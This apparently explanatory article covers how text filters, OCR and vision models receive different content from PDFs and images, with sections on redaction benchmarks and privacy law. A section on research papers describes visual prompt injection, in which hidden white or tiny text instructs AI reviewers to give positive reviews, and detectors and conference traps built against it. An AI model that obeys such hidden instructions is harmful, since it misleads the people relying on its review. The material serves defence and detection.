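# Hidden information in figures, layouts and images: redaction, moderation and prompt injection for vision models

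## How vision models read a page and what text filters miss

A vision model, also called a vision-language model or multimodal large language model, is a language model that accepts images as well as text. People give these models invoices, medical forms, slides, screenshots and photographs, and ask for a summary, a transcription or an answer. Many of the checks that organisations run on such material are text filters, which inspect only characters. Keyword lists, personal-data detectors and text classifiers are examples.

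Organisations use text filters for redaction, for moderation and to defend against prompt injection. Redaction means permanently removing chosen content from a document before others receive it. Moderation means deciding whether content breaks a service's rules. *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides moderation by a vision model into perception, in which the model extracts content such as written words from the image, and reasoning, in which it returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. *Block harmful images with content filters*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, defines prompt injection as input that aims to override the developer's instructions to the model. When the overriding instructions are in an image, this is called visual prompt injection.

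All of this depends on the filter and the model receiving the same content, and they often do not when a page has pictures.

### The text route

Suppose a clinic publishes its annual report as a PDF. One page has a paragraph that thanks a patient by name, followed by a bar chart of cases of a rare disease by village, with no numbers on the bars. A photograph at the bottom shows the reception desk, with an appointment letter facing the camera.

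On the text route, software opens the file and collects its text layer, the machine-readable characters stored in a PDF. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) explains that a PDF is a set of drawing commands, which place letter shapes, draw lines and paint images. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) shows part of such a record for its own title. Each letter has a separate entry with coordinates, a font and a size, but nothing marks where a paragraph begins or which column comes first. Extraction software has to guess, for instance by treating large type as a heading and nearby letters as one column. A wrong guess can split a surname in two, so a filter looking for that name has only fragments to match.

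The guess will usually be right for the clinic's paragraph, so the text filter receives a clean string with the patient's name in it. *Vision Token Masking Alone Cannot Prevent PHI Leakage in Medical Document OCR* (Young, 2025) lists the usual methods for medical records: pattern rules for identifiers with a fixed form, such as social security numbers, and trained models for names and free text. Young also points out that these tools run only after extraction, so a plain copy of the sensitive text may already be in memory or in a log.

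Text extraction handles the chart worse. It recovers the village names and axis numbers, which are stored as characters, but not the bars, which are only rectangles. When Hugging Face's team extracted text from PDFs to train language models, charts yielded tick labels and stray numbers with no connection to the surrounding text. The team therefore tested a rule that drops text from a picture when too small a share of its characters are letters. Such a rule is sensible for training data, but a privacy check that runs after it might never receive the chart's labels.

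The letter on the desk in the photograph adds no characters to the text layer, because the whole photograph is a single command to paint an image. To read the letter, software needs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into characters with positions on the page. Poznanski and colleagues date the first OCR research to the 1950s, the first commercial tools to the late 1970s and Tesseract, the first high-quality open-source toolkit, to 2006. Traditional systems find the text with one component, then recognise it with another.

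If the clinic had printed the page and scanned it, the whole page would be an image, like the photograph. A plain scan has no text layer until somebody runs OCR, which is why, as *PubMed-OCR* (2026) notes, collections built by parsing PDFs largely leave out scanned pages. Hugging Face's team labelled 1,388 complete PDFs from a web crawl and marked 144 of them, about one in ten, as needing OCR. Among 232 files that the crawl had cut short, often because they were too large, the team marked 83. The team chose these files to train a classifier, so the shares are only a rough guide to the public web, and they would be very different for an archive of paper records.

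### The image route

The other route begins by drawing the page. Software carries out the PDF's commands and produces a grid of coloured dots, called pixels, much as a printer would. The printed paragraph and the letter on the desk are now both shapes in a picture, and the picture leaves out anything underneath another object.

Next comes resizing. Models take in their input in units called tokens, and each image has a limited budget of them. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* works through an A4 scan of 1075 × 1520 pixels. The company's Claude models divide an image into squares of 28 pixels a side and count one token for each, so the cost is

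⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For this scan that makes 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, over the standard budget of 1,568. The system therefore shrinks the image to 924 × 1307 pixels, which costs 33 × 47 = 1,551. A line of 6-point type, the size of a small footnote, goes from about 11 pixels high to about 9. Claude models with the larger budget of 4,784 tokens would take the same scan unchanged.

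The effect can be much stronger. According to OpenAI's guide to image inputs, the gpt-6-astra model keeps an image's original dimensions by default unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, while the "low" setting fits the image inside a 512-pixel square. At that setting, the clinic's footnote would be less than 4 pixels high, too small for anyone to read. People who send a PDF have even less control, because Anthropic renders the pages on its own servers at dimensions the sender cannot set.

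The squares are called patches. Their size varies: 28 pixels a side for Claude, 32 for many of OpenAI's models, 16 in DeepSeek-OCR, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built to transcribe documents. A vision encoder, which is a neural network, turns the patches into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what each part of the picture shows. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, describe their encoder in enough detail to follow a page through it:

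1. A page image of 1024 × 1024 pixels gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches.
2. The first part of the encoder compares patches mainly within small windows, where the strokes of a letter lie close together.
3. A compressor merges the 4,096 vectors into 256, one sixteenth as many.
4. The second part compares all 256 with one another, which relates a heading to its column or a label to its bar.
5. A language model receives the 256 vectors, together with the user's request, and writes out the text.

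Google's *Vision understanding* describes a different compression scheme, in which the model averages each 3 × 3 block of neighbouring patches into one vector, reducing 2,520 patches to 280.

DeepSeek-OCR is designed to compress text. Long texts take a lot of computation for language models to process, and Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether an image of a text could replace the text using a fraction of the tokens. Each of the 256 vectors corresponds to an area of 64 × 64 pixels, which holds roughly four lines of ten letters on an A4 page in 10-point type. The input no longer contains the exact characters, so the language model reconstructs them and can use its knowledge of the language to fill in what the image leaves unclear.

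Researchers disagree about how much it relies on that knowledge. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, gave DeepSeek-OCR text with corrupted words or sentences, so that grammar and meaning no longer helped. Its accuracy fell sharply, and traditional OCR systems did better. This is a concern for anyone who has to find identifiers, because context can help a model read a thank-you paragraph but not the seventh digit of a policy number. Poznanski and colleagues also found that models given only the page image tended to complete unfinished sentences, or to invent text where the image was ambiguous. A fluent transcript from a vision model is therefore weak evidence of exactly which characters the page contains.

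Reading a page as an image preserves the information that text extraction drops, such as the heights of bars in a chart, the words in a letter shown on a desk, and the position of a paragraph on the page. Wei and colleagues trained their model to turn charts into tables using 10 million charts they had drawn by computer, each paired with a table of its contents.

### What reaches the model in practice

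Commercial services increasingly use both routes at once. In November 2024, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Claude API* that Claude had begun to accept PDFs and process their visual content as well as their text. The following May, Willison (2025) released *llm-pdf-to-images*, a small tool that converts each page of a PDF into a compressed image, for models that accepted images but not yet PDFs.

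By late 2026, the three largest American AI suppliers all process PDFs as page images by default. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes converting every page into an image and supplying it alongside the page's extracted text. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same combination for all its models with vision. Google's *Document understanding* says Gemini models also process pages by vision and, since Gemini 3, receive any text embedded in the file. This documentation doesn't report how many documents each service handles, but it shows that developers who send an ordinary PDF are sending images, even if they don't realize it.

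The file format, the platform's settings and the choice of model can all affect what a vision model receives. If the clinic uploads its report to OpenAI as a Word file, the model receives only the text, not the chart or the photograph. OpenAI advises developers who need the charts to convert the file to PDF first. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, one way of calling Claude sends only a PDF's text unless the developer turns on citations. Anthropic estimates that a three-page PDF uses about 1,000 tokens without page images and about 7,000 with them. OpenAI renders PDF pages in high detail by default for GPT-5.6 and later models, and in low detail for earlier ones. After an upgrade, a model may therefore be able to read small print that the older one could not, even if the file and the filter in front of the model haven't changed.

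Vision models rely most on the image when a document is scanned. Google Cloud's *Document understanding* lists OCR for scanned PDFs as off by default for Gemini models on its platform. The model reads the page as an image, and a text filter has no extracted text to inspect unless the developer produces some.

Filters have been slower to change. Model Armor, a Google service that screens what goes into and comes out of language models, gained image screening only on June 25, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026). Developers who call the service directly can now submit text, documents and images. Developers can also connect it through other Google products, but Google Cloud states that all but one of these integrations scan only text. The exception accepts documents but does not screen the images embedded in them, so it would not examine the clinic's photograph.

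Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock Guardrails, checks text by default and images only if the developer turns that option on. If an image contains writing, the filter evaluates only the first 100 words. A full page of prose has several hundred, so most of a scanned page goes unchecked. Neither company hides these limits, but a developer who just turns the product on could miss them.

### Four kinds of mismatch

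The gaps between people, filters, models and files fall into four kinds, and they call for different remedies.

Some content is visible to people but never reaches the text filter. Any reader of the report can make out the patient's name on the appointment letter on the clinic's desk, but the filter receives no characters from the photograph. OCR or a vision model can catch much of what the filter misses, provided it processes the image at a resolution that keeps the letter legible.

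Other content reaches the model without people noticing it. A human reviewer can easily overlook a sentence in very pale grey on a white margin, but its pixels differ from the background and the model may read it. An attacker can also prepare an image whose appearance changes when software shrinks it, so a reviewer who looks at the original does not see the image the model received.

A file can also store content that the page does not show. The clinic's photograph may still contain the coordinates of where it was taken. Opening the report will not reveal them, and asking a model may not either, since OpenAI's models do not process image metadata. Anyone who extracts the picture with ordinary software can read them. Similarly, in a failed black-box redaction, the rectangle covers a name on the page, but the name remains in the text layer. A service that sends extracted text along with the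 page image may pass the name to the model.

Finally, a page can reveal facts that nobody wrote on it. In the clinic's chart, the bar for the smallest village reaches the line marked 1. The text layer contains the village's name and the axis numbers, which are harmless on their own, but a vision model can work out the value from the bar's height. The chart doesn't name the one patient, but in a village of eighty people the neighbours may know who it is.

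## Comparing what each reader of a file receives

A reviewer can find mismatches in a file by listing what each reader receives and comparing the lists. The readers are a person looking at the page, the text extractor that feeds the filter, an OCR engine working from an image of the page, and the vision model. What each one receives depends first on the file type.

| Input | Person | Text extractor | OCR engine | Vision model |
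|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF exported from a word processor | The page as drawn | The text layer, including text nobody can see | Visible words, including words in pictures | Page images, usually with the extracted text |
| Scanned PDF | The page as drawn | Nothing, or text from an earlier OCR run | Visible words | Page images, plus any earlier OCR text |
| Word or PowerPoint file | Pages or slides with their charts | Text, sometimes with comments and speaker notes | Nothing until someone converts the file to images | Often text alone |
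| Spreadsheet | The open sheet, without hidden rows | Cell contents, often including hidden rows | Nothing until someone converts the file to images | Cell contents, sometimes only the first rows |
| Photograph or screenshot | The picture | Nothing, unless the tool reads metadata | Words in the picture | The picture, often resized |

Google says Gemini, like OpenAI's models, receives only the text of documents other than PDFs. For spreadsheets, OpenAI reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary. A model asked to check a spreadsheet for patient names can therefore miss names that appear after row 1,000.

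### Making the lists

The check should start from the exact file that will go out, because another export can add or remove content.

1. Open the file in an ordinary viewer and note the names, numbers, faces and places on each page.
2. Run the extraction tool that the filter depends on and save its output. Then list what else the file stores, such as comments, form entries, alternative text, metadata, attachments and layers.
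3. Convert each page to an image and run OCR on it.
4. Shrink the images to the size the model will receive and read them again. If the service also supplies extracted text, add it to the model's list.
5. Compare the lists. Words in the text layer that OCR did not return are probably invisible on the page. Words that only OCR returned are in pictures, so the filter missed them. Anything on the person's list alone depends on something other than words, such as a face, a colour or the height of a bar.

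Most surprises come from the second step. Annotations are comments, highlights and form entries that a PDF stores separately from the page's main content. A viewer may show a comment only as a small icon, and some software leaves comments out when it converts a page to an image. Alternative text describes a picture for people who use screen readers. Sighted reviewers rarely see it, and it may name everyone in the photograph.

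Pasting a chart from a spreadsheet program into a Word or PowerPoint file can embed the whole workbook, including columns the chart does not use. A colleague who double-clicks the chart gets the workbook, though the model may receive none of it. Exporting to PDF normally leaves only the drawing.

PDFs can also contain layers that the author has switched off. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a study of hidden instructions in documents, found that ChatGPT could read text in such a layer and text placed outside the page's outer boundary. The common extraction tool pdftotext missed both, so a filter that relied on it would have inspected less text than the model received. Services may have changed since then, and the OpenAI and Google guides do not specify whether extracted text includes comments or alternative text. Developers can test this by putting a different harmless word in each of these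 places in a dummy file and asking the model to repeat the words, though a model that fails to repeat a word may still have received it.

Metadata is worth checking separately, especially when working files accompany the finished document. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) examined the source files behind 2.7 million papers on arXiv, which hosts papers released before peer review. In 11% of submissions, the metadata revealed usernames that the finished PDF did not, and in 2.9% it revealed email addresses. Source files for 7,326 submissions contained GPS coordinates. In 235 cases the coordinates were within commuting distance of one another, and nine of the ten cases sampled covered both research buildings and residential areas. Another 269 submissions used LaTeX packages meant for redaction, which suggests that authors hid words in the PDF but published them in the source.

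For the fourth step, Anthropic publishes code that computes the exact size Claude's system shrinks an image to. The company recommends that developers shrink images themselves before uploading, so that their copy matches the one Claude receives. Google scales PDF pages down to fit within 3072 × 3072 pixels and enlarges small ones to 768 × 768.

A model can receive a much smaller image than the one uploaded. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, the "high" detail setting of GPT-5.6 reduces a 6000 × 6000 image from 35,344 patches to 2,500. Each patch is 32 pixels wide, so the resized image is 1600 pixels a side, and a letter 30 pixels high shrinks to 8. The full-size original still matters for privacy because anyone who receives it can zoom in, but a reviewer checking for prompt injection needs to look at the resized copy.

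For PDFs, OpenAI and Google let developers choose a level of detail for the page images, such as low or high. Developers who want closer control can convert the pages to images themselves and send those. This removes the text layer, along with anything hidden in it. The model then has to read every character from the images, so long numbers and unusual names need checking.

### Meaning that depends on layout

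Comparing words is not enough, because the position of a word can determine whom it describes. Suppose the clinic's annual report includes this table:

| Patient | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A. Moreau | 12 May | |
| B. Keller | 14 May | Positive |

Moreau's result has not arrived yet, so its cell in the table is empty. An extractor that reads down the columns and skips empty cells returns "Patient A. Moreau B. Keller Tested 12 May 14 May Result Positive". Keller's positive result now seems to belong to Moreau, and a model that summarises this text could report that Moreau tested positive. An editor who removes Keller's name and date from the text would leave "Positive" next to Moreau's name and date.

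Text extraction can also lose the answers on a form. If a patient ticks "No" beside "Smoker", and the tick is a drawn line, the extractor may return only "Smoker Yes No". Software that reads straight across a two-column page can join half a sentence about one person to half a sentence about someone else.

A page header can make everything below it sensitive. If "HIV clinic" is printed once above an attendance list, each name on the list becomes health information. Filters often check long documents in pieces, and a piece from the middle of the list would contain names but not the header.

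Strikethrough and colour also disappear easily. In a PDF, the line through a word is usually a separate drawing, so an allergy that a nurse has crossed out can look current in the extracted text. If a staff rota shows people on sick leave in red, the text extractor and the OCR engine return the names without the colour. The vision model receives the colour, as a person does, unless someone has scanned the page in black and white. The model may still misinterpret a cue it receives, particularly when the extracted text supplied with the image puts the words in a different order.

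### Hidden text in research papers

White or tiny text exploits the same loss of layout. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 arXiv preprints contained hidden instructions asking AI tools for favourable reviews. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) searched arXiv for typical phrases and counted 18 such manuscripts. Ten asked for a positive review, three for acceptance and two for both, while the other three gave the model a detailed outline of strengths to praise and minor weaknesses to mention.

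A human reviewer would see a blank area on the page. A chatbot that received the text layer would get the instruction mixed in with the paper's own sentences, without the colour or size that hid it. OCR of the page would normally return no text from that area.

It is less clear how well the instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test in which the model still listed weaknesses despite one of these hidden prompts. The model would also have reviewed the paper favourably without the prompt. In Lin's own test, hidden prompts changed nothing when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Lin also cites research in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, so the wording and set-up probably matter a lot.

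Lin also gives a success rate of 98.6% for hidden instructions, but that figure comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether hidden instructions could make models include an invented citation in a review. That is a much smaller change than a different verdict.

The count of 18 is a minimum, because authors could remove an instruction before posting the paper publicly. Some probably did, since Pennekamp and colleagues later found nine submissions with such instructions commented out in the source, where they no longer affect the PDF.

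A Waseda University professor who co-authored one of the papers told Nikkei Asia that the text was a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI against the rules. Lin replies that a genuine trap would not need to benefit the author, because a request for something neutral or plainly wrong would expose the reviewer just as well.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set a trap of this kind in 2026. According to the organisers' account, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), reviewers worked under one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

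The organisers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid text in each PDF instructing any language model to include both phrases in its review. They flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban, and a person checked each one. ICML rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of these reviewers, who were reviewing in connection with their own submissions. The first version of the statement had wrongly linked all 506 to the rejected papers.

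Random choice is what protects honest reviewers. Rao and colleagues, whose work ICML adapted, do not try to judge whether a review sounds like a machine. Suppose a dictionary has W phrases and a human-written review happens to contain k of them. The chance that one of these is the phrase drawn for that paper is k/W. Adding this up over n reviews limits the chance of even one false accusation:

P(at least one false accusation) ≤ (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ) / W

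In one version, the phrase is an invented citation, chosen from 109,989 possibilities, at the start of the review. If ten honest reviews happened to open with a citation from that list, the limit would be 10/109,989, or about 1 in 11,000. When the total is too high, the method drops some reviews or phrases from the test. ICML put its own probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

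However, the method misses many violations. Reviewers could find the hidden text or rewrite the model's answer, and the technique was public for almost the entire review period. Before the submission deadline, most models the organisers tested followed the instructions more than 80% of the time. The organisers suspect the result depends partly on how a model reads the PDF. Rao and colleagues had noted that white text would not work on a model that reads pages by OCR.

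Conferences and companies can look for hidden text by automatically comparing a file's text layer with what OCR reads from the page. Murray's tool first searches the text layer for passages that resemble instructions. It then draws the smallest area of the page containing each passage, runs OCR on it and reports words that OCR did not return. This does not require knowing how someone hid the words. The OCR engine could read almost-white letters that people could not see on a white background, so Murray blurs low-contrast areas first.

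In 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025, the tool raised three alarms, all false. It also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected. The second result is weaker than it looks because Murray found many of the documents by searching for stock phrases, some of which were on the tool's list. The tool would also miss a hidden patient name, because a name does not resemble an instruction. For redaction, the comparison has to cover every passage, and OCR mistakes will cause more false alarms.

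In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) measured how well a filter performs when it receives only the extracted text. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and held some back for testing. PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, caught only 25% of the injected files. A detector that also used position, colour and size caught 971 of 973, with a false positive rate of 4%.

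The comparison favours the second detector because the researchers trained it on files from the same generator. Two detectors that used structure without the text did much worse. The better one scored 0.65 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.96 for the combined detector. The experiment supports checking a PDF before reducing it to text, but doesn't show how well this works on ordinary documents.

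### Deciding what to protect

The lists show what each reader receives. Deciding which entries to remove requires a definition of identifying information, and European and American law define it differently.

Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A person can be identified directly or indirectly, for instance by a name, an identification number, a location or features of their physical, genetic or social identity. The definition covers information in any format, so a recognisable face is personal data just as a typed name is.

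Under Recital 26, which explains how to apply the definition, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including singling them out from a group. Those means depend on cost, time and available technology, so the answer changes over time. For example, a blurred letter in a photograph may become identifying once cheap software can read it.

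The recital also covers linkage keys, which are numbers or codes that lead to a person through another record. Replacing a name with a case number does not make the data anonymous if someone can use additional information to restore the name. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice added in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data may be personal data for one recipient and not for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the person. The recipients of a published report include neighbours, employers and journalists.

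The American health privacy law HIPAA offers a checklist called the safe harbour. It applies to healthcare providers, insurers and others that the law covers, and it requires them to remove 18 types of identifier relating to patients or their relatives, employers or household members:

- names, and places smaller than a state, except that the first three digits of a postcode may stay if they cover more than 20,000 people
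- dates relating to the person, except the year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers, including number plates
- fingerprints, voiceprints and other biometric identifiers
- full-face photographs and comparable images
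- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

Even then, the organisation must not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, HIPAA allows a qualified expert to determine that the risk of identification is very small.

A practical check can start by going through the four readers' lists with the HIPAA list, which names concrete things to look for. It can then apply the harder test in Recital 26 of the GDPR, which is whether somebody could work out who the person is from what remains. In the clinic's chart, the village names already fail the HIPAA safe harbour, and under the GDPR one case among eighty residents may single someone out even without a name. Confidential prices, passwords and trade secrets need a separate list, because privacy law doesn't cover them.

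### A completed comparison

The table below applies the procedure to the clinic's report, with the test results added and a patient waiting at the desk in the photograph. The clinic plans to publish the PDF and send it to a service that gives the model both page images and extracted text. The last row covers the Word version, which the clinic also plans to share.

| Content | Person | Text extractor | OCR engine | Vision model | Decision |
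|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph thanking a patient | Name | Name | Name | Name, from both image and text | Remove unless the patient has authorised it |
| Bar chart of cases by village | One case in the smallest village | Village names and axis numbers | Village names and axis numbers | Labels and bar heights | Combine villages or remove the chart |
| Appointment letter in the photograph | Name and date, on zooming in | Nothing | Name and date, if sharp enough | Name and date, if legible after resizing | Remove from the picture |
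| Face of the waiting patient | Face | Nothing | Nothing | Face | Remove unless the patient has authorised it |
| Alternative text naming that patient | Nothing, unless using a screen reader | Name, if the tool reads alternative text | Nothing | Unknown until tested | Rewrite without the name |
| Table of test results | Each result beside its patient | Names and results, possibly mismatched | Names and results, possibly mismatched | Correct layout, perhaps with conflicting text | Remove the whole table |
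| Editor's comment with a patient's phone number | An icon or a pop-up note | Number, if the tool reads comments | Number, if the page image shows the comment | Unknown until tested | Delete |
| GPS position stored in the photograph | Nothing | Nothing, unless the tool reads metadata | Nothing | Nothing from the page image | Delete |
| White text left over from a draft, with a case number | Nothing | Case number | Usually nothing | Case number, from the extracted text | Delete from the text layer |
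| Workbook behind the chart, with one row per patient (Word version) | Every row, after double-clicking | Every row, if the tool opens embedded files | Nothing | Nothing, if the service takes only the document's text | Replace the chart with a picture that passes the same checks |

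## Finding personal identifiers in page images

The clinic now knows what to remove from its report. To remove a name from a page image, software also needs the name's position. This is usually given as a box, the pixel coordinates of a rectangle around the words. A name printed in a header, a table and a signature needs three boxes.

There are two main ways to produce boxes around the identifiers on a page. One runs OCR, searches the recognised text for identifiers and converts each match into a position on the page. The other gives the page image to a vision model and asks it for the boxes. Both look for written identifiers, so recognising a person from a face or plotted data is a separate task.

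### OCR followed by a text detector

Presidio, an open-source redaction tool from Microsoft, uses OCR and a text detector, and so do many commercial services. Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov (2026), in *LeakageBench*, a test of redaction on page images published in September, ran nine pipelines of this kind. A page goes through them like this:

1. An OCR engine reads the page and returns each word with its own box.
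2. Software joins the words into one text and keeps track of where each word came from.
3. A detector searches the text and marks the stretches that look like identifiers, with a type such as "name" or "phone number".
4. Software finds the OCR words behind each marked stretch and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses them.
5. A drawing tool covers the rectangle.

In the clinic's results table, OCR might return "A." in a box from 100 to 118 pixels across the page and "Moreau" in a box from 126 to 196. The merged box runs from 100 to 196 pixels.

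Each step can lose an identifier. If OCR misreads a digit or skips a faint line, the detector has nothing to match. OCR can also separate words that belong together. In *Exploring AI-Based System Design for Pixel-Level Protected Health Information Detection* (Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues, 2025), one OCR engine put "Physician" and "Charlotte Lu" into different boxes, which made it harder to tell whether the name was a doctor's or a patient's. The detector can only report the types of identifier it covers, and many detectors don't cover policy or case numbers.

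Mapping detected text back to its position on the page can also cause errors. When a name starts at the end of one line and finishes on the next, the smallest rectangle around both words can cover two whole lines. If the LeakageBench pipelines can't match a correctly detected name to any OCR words, they discard the finding and the name stays on the page.

### A vision model that returns boxes

The direct method has fewer steps. The developer sends the model the page image and a list of identifier types, and asks for the type, text and bounding box of every instance. In LeakageBench, the GPT models gave coordinates on a grid from 0 to 999, which software then converted to pixels. On a page 2,200 pixels high, each grid step is about 2.2 pixels.

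A vision model can use the layout to decide what a number means, and a developer can add a new type of identifier with one line in the prompt. But the model has to read the page, choose what is sensitive and measure positions in one go. Some models return output that software can't parse, which leaves the whole page without boxes. Others transcribe a name correctly but put the box slightly above it. Truong and colleagues gave whole medical images to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it returned no coordinates, so they could use it to flag images but not to redact them.

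A code tool such as OpenAI's Code Interpreter can help by letting a model run small programs while it works, for instance to crop and enlarge part of a page before answering.

### Scoring a box

Comparing the two designs requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as a hit. The usual rule sets a minimum intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box and the correct box share, divided by the total area they cover together. IoU runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical boxes. In LeakageBench's main results, a hit must have an IoU of at least 0.75.

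Counting hits gives two rates. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of identifiers that received one. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

LeakageBench calculates a localization F1 for each page, ignoring the type of identifier, and averages the results. A system that draws 16 boxes and correctly locates 8 of 10 identifiers has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.62.

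IoU is a rather poor measure of redaction. For example, an identifier 100 pixels wide and 20 high has an area of 2,000 pixels. A black box of 120 × 28 pixels placed over it hides every character, but the IoU is 2,000 / 3,360, or 0.60, so LeakageBench counts the identifier as leaked. A box over only the first 80 pixels of its width has an IoU of 1,600 / 2,000, or 0.80, and passes, even though the last two digits would still be readable if the identifier were a ten-digit number.

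Small slips matter a great deal for text. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *GroundAnything*, a study of how vision models locate things, worked out the effect for two boxes of the same size. If one is shifted sideways by δ and both have width w, then

IoU = (w − δ) / (w + δ)

An IoU of 0.75 therefore allows a shift of only w/7. The same fraction applies vertically, where lines of text are short. For text 20 pixels high, a box of exactly the right size fails if it sits 3 pixels too low.

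A better measure for redaction is coverage, the share of the identifier that the box hides. In the example above, coverage is 100% for the large box and 80% for the short one. LeakageBench does not report coverage, but it acknowledges that IoU doesn't directly measure pixel coverage of skewed or handwritten text. Anyone using these tools can enlarge every box by a few pixels before covering the text. That lowers the IoU but hides more of the identifier, at the risk of covering part of a neighbouring word.

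### What LeakageBench tested

LeakageBench has 500 page images from 291 public American business documents. Of these pages, 222 come from advertising invoices and receipts, 165 from emails, letters and other free-form filings, and 113 from an archive of industry documents. The benchmark has no medical records or heavily handwritten pages.

Two of the authors drew tight boxes around 11,954 identifiers, almost 24 a page. They both annotated 50 of the pages as a check and agreed almost completely. The identifiers fall into three groups:

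- 3,779 direct identifiers: names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers
- 536 linkage keys, such as invoice, contract, policy and case numbers
- 7,400 contextual identifiers, mostly dates and organisation names, which can help to identify someone in combination with other facts.

The other 239 are signatures and advertising reference codes. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues call the direct identifiers and linkage keys critical. There are 4,315 of them, an average of 8.63 a page.

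F1 can be fairly high even when almost every page is unsafe, because one missed name is enough to expose someone. The study therefore also reports a page leakage rate, the share of pages with at least one missed identifier that should have been hidden. The critical page leakage rate counts only critical identifiers. In the main results, a box must also have the right type, so a phone number labeled as a case number counts as leaked.

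The table gives results for all 14 systems at the 0.75 threshold and a looser threshold of 0.50. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues did not train or tune any of the systems on these pages.

| System | How it reads the page | F1 at 0.75 | Critical page leakage at 0.75 | F1 at 0.50 | Critical page leakage at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Tesseract OCR | 0.137 | 99.0% | 0.448 | 96.4% |
| Presidio with a GLiNER detector | Amazon Textract OCR | 0.248 | 98.6% | 0.529 | 96.8% |
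| GLiNER-base | Amazon Textract OCR | 0.216 | 97.8% | 0.403 | 94.9% |
| GLiNER multi-PII | Amazon Textract OCR | 0.245 | 97.2% | 0.432 | 93.9% |
| NVIDIA GLiNER PII | Amazon Textract OCR | 0.288 | 98.6% | 0.567 | 97.2% |
| GLiNER2 | Amazon Textract OCR | 0.156 | 99.4% | 0.311 | 97.6% |
| Amazon Comprehend | Amazon Textract OCR | 0.304 | 96.8% | 0.589 | 90.1% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Amazon Textract OCR | 0.164 | 99.0% | 0.272 | 96.4% |
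| Google DLP | Google's own OCR | 0.076 | 100% | 0.286 | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Directly | 0.073 | 99.8% | 0.224 | 97.8% |
| InternVL3-38B | Directly | 0.012 | 100% | 0.090 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Directly | 0.044 | 100% | 0.242 | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Directly | 0.090 | 99.0% | 0.369 | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with code tool | Directly, with cropping and zooming | 0.249 | 96.8% | 0.614 | 77.5% |

At 0.75, Amazon Comprehend, a text analysis service, had the best F1 score, 0.304. The code tool raised GPT-5.5's F1 score from 0.090 to 0.249. Both systems still had a critical page leakage rate of 96.8%.

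At a threshold of 0.50, GPT-5.5 with the tool overtakes Amazon Comprehend on F1, and its critical page leakage rate falls to 77.5%, compared with 90.1% for Comprehend. At the very strict threshold of 0.95, every system's leakage rate was at least 99.8%.

Requiring a box to have the right label makes little difference to leakage. When Vijaya Kumar and colleagues accepted any well-placed box regardless of label, critical page leakage at 0.75 still ranged from 94.5% to 100%. Most leaking pages had several misses. Even Amazon Comprehend, which left the fewest, left an average of 5.3 critical identifiers on each leaking page.

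### Where the errors came from

Vijaya Kumar and colleagues traced leaked critical identifiers to their causes, again accepting any label. For Amazon Comprehend, 56.5% of the traceable leaks were box failures, in which a box overlapped the identifier but fell short of the 0.75 threshold. Another 23.0% were detector misses, in which OCR read the text but no box overlapped the identifier. OCR failures accounted for 20.3%. Box failures were the largest cause in seven of the nine OCR pipelines.

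For the vision models, the pattern depends on the model:

| Vision model | Leaked critical identifiers | Unusable output | No overlapping box | Box overlaps but fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4,013 | 27.8% | 20.5% | 51.7% |
| InternVL3-38B | 4,274 | 36.9% | 35.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4,060 | 0% | 16.5% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,787 | 0% | 3.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with code tool | 2,549 | 0% | 0.9% | 98.9% |

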